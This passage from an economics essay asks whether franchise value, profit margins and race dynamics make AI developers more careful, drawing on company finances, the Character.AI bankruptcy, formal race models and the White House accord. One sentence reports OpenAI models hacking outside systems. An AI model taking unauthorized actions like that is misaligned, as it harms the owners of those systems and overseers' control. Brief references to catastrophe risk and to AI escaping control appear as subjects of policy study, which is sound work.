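The franchise-value argument could apply to any firm whose owners expect rents and would lose them after a failure. Managers at the leading AI developers choose how much risk to take when they decide how to train a model and how long to test it before release. It is less clear that these companies have rents to protect, that a safety failure would end those rents, or that higher rents would make the companies more careful.

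### Current profits and expected profits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, roughly broke even in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

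OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is much further from profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
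| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted margin in the previous quarter | 19% | −150% |

The revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made through its own partners (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

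Current profits account for little of these companies' valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year. Even if this were all permanent rent, it would be worth only $100 billion at a discount rate of 10%, so most of the valuation depends on profits that Anthropic does not yet earn. OpenAI has no current profits, but *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

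Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and data centres. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article on the company's share prospectus, reports that about $448 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to meet these commitments, although about $214 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as partners finding finance. If growth stalled for long enough, its owners could have the same motive to gamble as the owners of an insolvent thrift. That point does not look close, since Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

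Google and Meta can subsidise AI development with their large advertising profits. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites forecasts that the four largest cloud companies would invest $665 billion in 2026, a scale of investment beyond most start-ups. The owners of a company like Google or Meta have a franchise in the ordinary sense, even if its AI products lose money. A disaster caused by those products could damage the advertising business too, so the owners could lose more than the margin on AI alone suggests.

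### Are models becoming a commodity?

If rival developers sell nearly identical models, competition will leave them few rents to protect. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect this to happen to companies that only sell access to a model. They start from the standard economic result that firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. At least three developers have models of similar quality and spend similar amounts on making them. Each can serve customers almost anywhere, so none has a local monopoly like that of a nineteenth-century railway. Customers can also switch easily, using software that sends requests to whichever provider they choose.

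Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading developers can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote earlier in 2026, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They expect developers to spend whatever they earn on training the next model, because any developer that stops will fall behind. They cite EMI as a warning. It invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

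Narayanan and Kapur nevertheless think developers can earn lasting profits by selling products and services built on their models. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because their customers find it expensive to leave. An AI agent that works with every team in a company could be even harder to replace, because it would accumulate knowledge that nobody had written down. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that developers might also improve their models by learning from how people use them, as Google did with search. But they point out that business customers usually keep the most useful data to themselves.

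Anthropic's results are consistent with either view. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of the total. Its adjusted margin fell largely because of expensive computing power. However, Narayanan and Kapur think a temporary shortage of computing capacity is supporting prices, so one good quarter does not refute their view. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue came from customers paying by the token. A company could charge this way for a commodity or for a product that customers would struggle to replace.

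Customers who cannot easily leave make a franchise more valuable, but also more likely to survive a safety failure. Suppose one developer's franchise is worth 100 and 10% of its customers would leave after a safety failure, while a competitor's franchise is worth 40 and half of its customers would leave. The first developer stands to lose 10 and the competitor 20, so the competitor has more reason to be careful even though its franchise is smaller.

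### Would a safety failure end the business?

When a bank becomes insolvent, the authorities can take it from its owners. An AI developer in the United States does not need a charter, so no supervisor can end its business by withdrawing one. Its owners would lose their franchise only if lawsuits or the loss of customers or investors destroyed it.

Lawsuits have so far concerned harm to individual users. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, settled cases over teenagers' deaths, according to Fortune (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first such case by a state. But developers could escape liability in several ways, according to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank. Courts may decide that a chatbot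 is a service rather than a product, or that other causes explain a suicide. If they treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, most claims will probably fail, though one federal judge declined to do so early in a case against Character.AI.

Investors may be able to punish a developer faster than courts can. A company that loses $10.9 billion a quarter depends on investors to keep funding it, much as a bank depends on its depositors. If a safety failure scared investors away, the company could go out of business before any trial began. A profitable developer, or one that is part of a large advertising company, would be less vulnerable to a loss of funding.

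Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what owners can lose, although safety failures were not its only cause and may not have been the main one. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming ["significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds"]. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it said that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its cash shortage. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

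Character.AI's accounts show that it spent $56.1 million on computing power from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It therefore had little franchise value in the sense of secure future profits, although investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

The business will probably continue under new owners. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales need court approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and creditors come before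 shareholders, so shareholders can expect little or nothing. This resembles the treatment Suarez recommends for banks, in which the business survives but its owners lose it.

However, the company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company may have to share whatever money it has left with its other creditors. State attorneys general have told the court that any sale must deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Otherwise, the new owner could acquire the business without paying for the harm the old company did.

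### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Limited liability caps what owners can lose, however much harm their company causes. The cap has no effect when the harm is small, and a company that has to pay for such harm in full has good reason to prevent it. But a catastrophe would do far more damage than the company could pay for, so most of the loss would fall on other people.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion to its owners and can pay for a precaution that removes a 1% chance of an accident. Suppose also that courts would make the developer pay for the harm from an accident until the owners' stake is worth nothing.

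| Harm if the accident happens ($ billion) | Average harm prevented ($ billion) | Average saving to owners ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Owners who care only about money would spend no more than $10 billion on the precaution, even if it prevented a hundred times that much harm on average. They have the same moral hazard as the owners of an insured bank, even without deposit insurance, because the public bears any loss beyond what the owners can lose, whether or not anyone has promised to cover it.

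The victims would also receive much less than the owners lost. Most of the value of Anthropic or OpenAI is expected profit, which would disappear in a disaster that ruined the company. Anthropic could draw on its $146.6 billion of available funds to pay victims, but it also has about $70 billion of spending commitments due within a year.

In the worst accidents, owners and managers could lose their lives, and limited liability would not protect them from that. This gives them a reason to be cautious even if their company has no franchise value to lose, provided they believe the danger is real and that their own caution would reduce it.

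### Profits to protect and a prize to win

In Keeley's argument, more valuable future profits make a bank more cautious because it is protecting profits it already earns. An AI developer may instead be competing for profits that it will earn only if it gets ahead, in which case more valuable profits can make it hurry.

Suppose a developer's existing business is worth V to its owners, and it is competing for a prize worth W, such as a dominant position in a new market. If it is careful, it has a 40% chance of winning the prize and a 1% chance of a disaster that ruins it. If it hurries, it has a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of ruin. With p as the chance of winning and q as the chance of ruin, the owners can expect

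(1 − q) × (V + pW)

| Existing business | Prize | Expected value if careful | Expected value if hurried | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 95.0 | Careful |
| 100 | 30 | 110.9 | 109.3 | Careful |
| 100 | 200 | 178.2 | 190.0 | Hurry |
| 500 | 200 | 574.2 | 570.0 | Careful |

The developer behaves like Keeley's bank when there is no prize. It starts to hurry once the prize is worth more than about half as much as its existing business. A developer with no existing business would hurry for any prize, however small.

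Whether a large prize leads a developer to hurry or to be careful depends on how much speed improves its chance of winning. In a disaster, the developer would lose the prize as well as its existing business, so a large prize is also a reason for caution. If hurrying raised the chance of winning only from 40% to 41%, the developer would be careful however large the prize was. Formal models of races also account for how competitors respond, but their results still depend on how much a lead is worth.

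A lead is worth less if competitors soon catch up and customers can switch to them. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition among the leading developers to continue, and they think it highly implausible that one will pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI. If they are right, a developer would gain less by hurrying. But 吕 reports that Anthropic warned investors in early November that AI might soon speed up progress to twice its 2018–2024 rate. Anthropic's safety policy uses this rate as a threshold, and on 10 November the company said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Faster progress would make a lead of a few months more valuable, though the lead might still not last.

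Share prices cannot show whether a developer's expected profits encourage caution or haste. Anthropic and OpenAI probably both have enormous franchise value by Keeley's usual measure, Tobin's q. But that measure combines the profits they would earn by keeping their present customers, which give them a reason to be careful, with the profits they would earn only by beating their rivals, which give them a reason to hurry. If their valuations fell, either or both of these reasons might be weaker.

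Existing profits give a company more to lose from a disaster, but they can also give it a reason to hurry. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, Google could lose much of its search business by developing AI too slowly. A bank with loyal depositors usually faces less of this pressure, because it can turn down a risky loan without losing its other customers.

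### When a rival causes the disaster

A careful bank can usually survive the failure of a reckless one and may even profit from it, as in Perotti and Suarez's model, but a careful AI developer might not survive a catastrophe caused by a rival, and it has little control over what its rivals do. The catastrophe could kill its customers or wreck the economy they work in. Even a smaller disaster might lead governments to stop every company from developing similar models.

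A developer has less reason to be careful if a rival's safety failure could destroy the developer's profits anyway, just as a bank's owners have less reason to protect profits that a panic at other banks could destroy. A more valuable franchise could restore the incentive, but rules that made rivals safer would also help, without the developer having to earn more. A careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to support safety rules that apply to all its competitors.

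The franchise-value argument works best for harms that are traceable to one company's product and that the company can afford to pay for. In such cases, competitors may benefit from a careless company's failure, as they do in banking. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. The timing suggests that legal pressure can change a product, although the company acted only after the deaths that led to some of those lawsuits. OpenAI, which faces similar claims, denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of a 16-year-old user, but has said it is working with mental health professionals to strengthen the chatbot's protections. A company with a profitable business and customers who can easily leave has a strong reason to prevent such harms, provided courts are willing to hold it responsible.

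## Margins, spare resources and safety spending at AI developers

A developer with good reason to be careful still needs spare resources to act on that reason. But a company can also use spare resources to train its next model sooner.

### What developers spend on safety

AI developers' written safety plans are easier to find than their safety budgets. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Outsiders can't tell from a framework how much a company spends on managing these risks.

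OpenAI made the best-known pledge of a specific amount. In July 2023 it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its total computing power as it bought more.

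A company would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from product improvements. If a developer spends 3% of its research budget on how future models might escape control and 12% on making its current model more reliable, it could truthfully report a safety share of either 3% or 15%.

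### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Older industries offer better evidence because authorities record accidents and many companies publish their accounts. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Airlines short of money may neglect safety, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

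Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, come closer to isolating the effect of money. They matched injury records from American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with debt and after cash flow dropped, and they fell when companies received extra cash. One source of extra cash was a 2004 law that temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits brought home. Congress passed the law for reasons unrelated to workplace safety, so safer workplaces are unlikely to have caused the windfall.

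Pressure to hit a target can affect worker safety even when a company is not short of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the target may have cut safety spending or pushed workers harder to reach it.

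These studies make it plausible that a struggling AI developer would neglect safety, but they are weaker evidence that a rich one would spend more on it. A company pays for many of its own workers' injuries through compensation and lost work, so it has a reason to prevent them once it can afford to. An AI developer has less financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

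The leading developers may also be shorter of time than of money. Anthropic had more than $146 billion of available funds in September 2026, but money cannot recover a month spent testing a model while a rival releases one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. At the time of the report, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought stock market pressure might make such decisions harder.

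### Safety that customers will pay for

Competition can increase safety spending when a company loses customers over its failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the provider can reduce such errors by training the model on more data.

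In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of errors, and β determines how quickly training reduces them. Each further batch of data helps less than the one before.

Suppose two agencies offer similar services and each earn 31.9. One trains its chatbot more thoroughly, which lowers its cost per unit from 0.50 to 0.45. With plausible values for the rest of Tsoy's formulas, its profit before paying for the training rises to 43.4, while its rival's falls to 27.8. The agency would pay up to 11.5 for an improvement that adds 7.4 to the two agencies' combined profits, because part of its gain comes from taking customers from its rival. Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

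The provider may invest too little in safety because it has to bargain with the businesses over the gains. If extra training costs 60 and saves the businesses 100, but the provider can raise its fees by only 50, it won't do the training. A legal minimum for safety increases investment in Tsoy's model, although a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

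Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the result probably does not extend to them. A travel agency can leave a provider whose model gives bad advice, but customers cannot easily judge which developer is more likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on catastrophes. Its evidence for neglect includes reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports suggest haste in particular cases but do not measure how much the companies spend.

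### When more resources make a race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. A disaster would harm all the developers in the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI leads to "doom".

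Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, each expects AGI to make it worse off on average but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk of doom if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises it if there are more.

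A simplified model of a race produces the same pattern and may explain it. In the model, winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster costs every firm 100, and owners discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that put all its resources into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI. The chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the share of its resources that it put into speed, so a winner that put in a quarter would have a 25% chance of causing one.

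| Number of firms | Risk of disaster | Risk with ten times the resources | Average wait for AGI | Wait with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6 years | 0.6 years |

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI on average, so it hurries partly out of impatience. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so the firms gain less by hurrying and both shift towards safety. With six firms, each expects to lose from AGI on average, so it has some reason to delay AGI even though it wants to win. With extra resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so each firm holds back less.

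The critical number in this example is 2 + W/L, where W is the value of winning safely and L is each firm's loss from a disaster. If the loss were only 25, the critical number would be six instead of three. Nobody has measured W or L for real developers, so we cannot tell from the model whether the industry is now above or below its critical number. But the model shows why richer developers are not always safer, even if every developer fears a disaster.

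### More safety spending or less speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026, not the Gan who studied Texas thrifts) compares the effects of spending more on safety and slowing down. It models three developers from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

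Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Slower progress gives developers more time to learn before they reach each new level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the dangers of each level.

In the main scenario, each developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety and 50% to capability research. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a shared rule set the pace that was most profitable for the three developers together, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan assumes the safety share and takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

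The three race because each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term is Nr because a developer that slows down alone removes only 1/N of the hazard that all N would remove by slowing together. The second term is the value of a head start, which depends on π, the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ, which measures how much a developer improves its odds of winning by arriving earlier. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so each developer requires a reduction of about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule.

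Gan then raises every developer's safety share:

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research, if they race | Risk of catastrophe, if they race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising safety research from 5% to 25% reduces risk by more than 20 percentage points, but each developer also races faster because extra safety makes speed less dangerous. A common rule with the original 5% for safety does far better than racing with 25%.

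The comparison depends on some extreme choices. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a complete pause. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%. Developers that race with a 25% safety share have no computing power left for customers, and Gan leaves revenue out of their objectives, although real companies need it. The model also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the developers do.

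If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, coordination has a smaller benefit, but the common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ fits Gan's assumed pace of racing, so the results are less reliable for a very fast transition.

The model also shows how a secure business could encourage restraint. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times the business each developer keeps if it survives, whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth only as much as that business, developers cut capability research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize is worth nine times as much as the business, the risk rises to 81%.

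### When two developers can hold back

A developer that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would lead its competitors to slow down too.

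*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, which neither of the previous models allows. Safety improves at a steady rate, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

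Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, but safety work can keep up with only half that speed. Staying within the safe limit would then reduce their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both firms are better off holding back if racing carries an effective disaster risk above about 5% a year. But each could do better still by pulling ahead while the other holds back, so they may still race.

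Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk:

- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- When it is high, a firm does better to hold back, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

A developer that cares more about future profits has more reason to limit its risks, as banks do in Hellmann and colleagues' model. Spare resources could therefore encourage restraint by letting a developer wait for those profits, because a company that must impress investors every few months cannot give much weight to profits several years away.

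Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its most capable model until release can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Independent checks on unreleased models could reduce that advantage, provided each firm learns enough from them to know whether its rivals are keeping to the agreed pace. Two firms that disagree about the danger may also fail to cooperate, since the one that thinks the risk is low would see little reason to wait.

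### Banking remedies applied to AI

Governments have tried to make banks safer in several ways, most of which have a rough equivalent for AI developers.

| Banking rule | Possible AI equivalent | Possible benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on entry | Mergers, or limits on who may train the most capable models | Fewer rivals to outrun | Survivors may spend their extra profits on speed |
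| Capital requirements | Funds or insurance set aside for harm | Owners lose more if their model causes harm | No company can cover a catastrophe |
| Ceilings on deposit rates | A common limit on the pace of capability research | A hasty developer cannot outrun a careful one | Someone has to measure the pace and enforce the limit |
| Supervision and closure | Outside audits, with power to stop a release | Problems come to light before a disaster | Audits alone do not force anyone to act |

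Consolidation reduces risk in both race models. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. However, a merger between two American companies would not reduce the number of foreign competitors. It would also leave fewer people in control of a powerful technology, a drawback that neither model includes.

Capital requirements make owners risk more of their own money, whereas limits on computing power only restrict what a developer can do. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such a limit always delays AGI, but if there are few firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could lead private firms to be more careful.

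A limit on pace that applies to all developers works much like Hellmann and colleagues' ceiling on deposit rates. Both restrict the competition that causes the danger, without relying on companies to use higher profits well. A binding limit on capability research could also make the number of developers matter less, as a limit on borrowing did for the number of banks in Corbae and Levine's model.

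Gan's other remedy, the opposite of protecting rents, is for every developer to publish its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared risk. In the model, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they published.

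### The White House accord

The main American response so far is closest to bank supervision, but without the power to close anything. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks for:

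- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

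Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow the developers down, because it neither limits their pace nor reduces what each gains from getting ahead. Audits could lower the risk by leading companies to do more safety research, as in the table of safety shares, or by making that research more productive. If the research became more productive, developers would race faster, which would offset roughly 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

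The thrift crisis is a reason for caution about audits, since regulators knowingly left insolvent thrifts open. An auditor hired by the developer has less power than those regulators had and may not want to lose a client. The accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, so customers, investors and rivals may never learn of a bad audit. It does leave open that governments might later write the four layers into law, which would make them binding but would still not limit speed.

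Any agreement on pace could also raise competition concerns, because rivals would jointly decide how fast to develop their products. Gan argues for treating agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

### The cost of protecting incumbents

Protecting developers' profits is an expensive way to pay for safety if they divide the extra money the way they divide the rest. Suppose limits on entry let a developer charge its customers $10 billion more a year. If it splits that money in the proportions Gan assumes for computing power, $500 million goes to safety and $5 billion to more capable models. Customers then pay $20 for each extra dollar spent on safety, and the race speeds up. Requiring the developer to spend another $500 million on safety would cost far less.

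The protection could still be worthwhile if it made owners more careful in everything they did. But owners also have a reason to hurry if a rival's breakthrough could destroy their profits, as with Google's search business.

Developers may waste some of the money, as American banks did when they competed by giving away toasters. Limits on entry could also keep out a safer developer, as restrictions on branching protected badly run banks.

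Protected companies also have a reason to spend money to keep their protection. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention in AI could mainly protect incumbents and their rents. This makes a developer's support for regulation hard to interpret. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want industry-wide rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety, so self-interest does not by itself make a rule bad.

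The details of a rule are more informative than the motives of its supporters. A limit on the pace of capability research restricts the companies already in the lead, while an expensive licence that only newcomers need leaves the leaders free to race. Such a licence resembles the minimum capital requirement in nineteenth-century America, which applied only to new banks.
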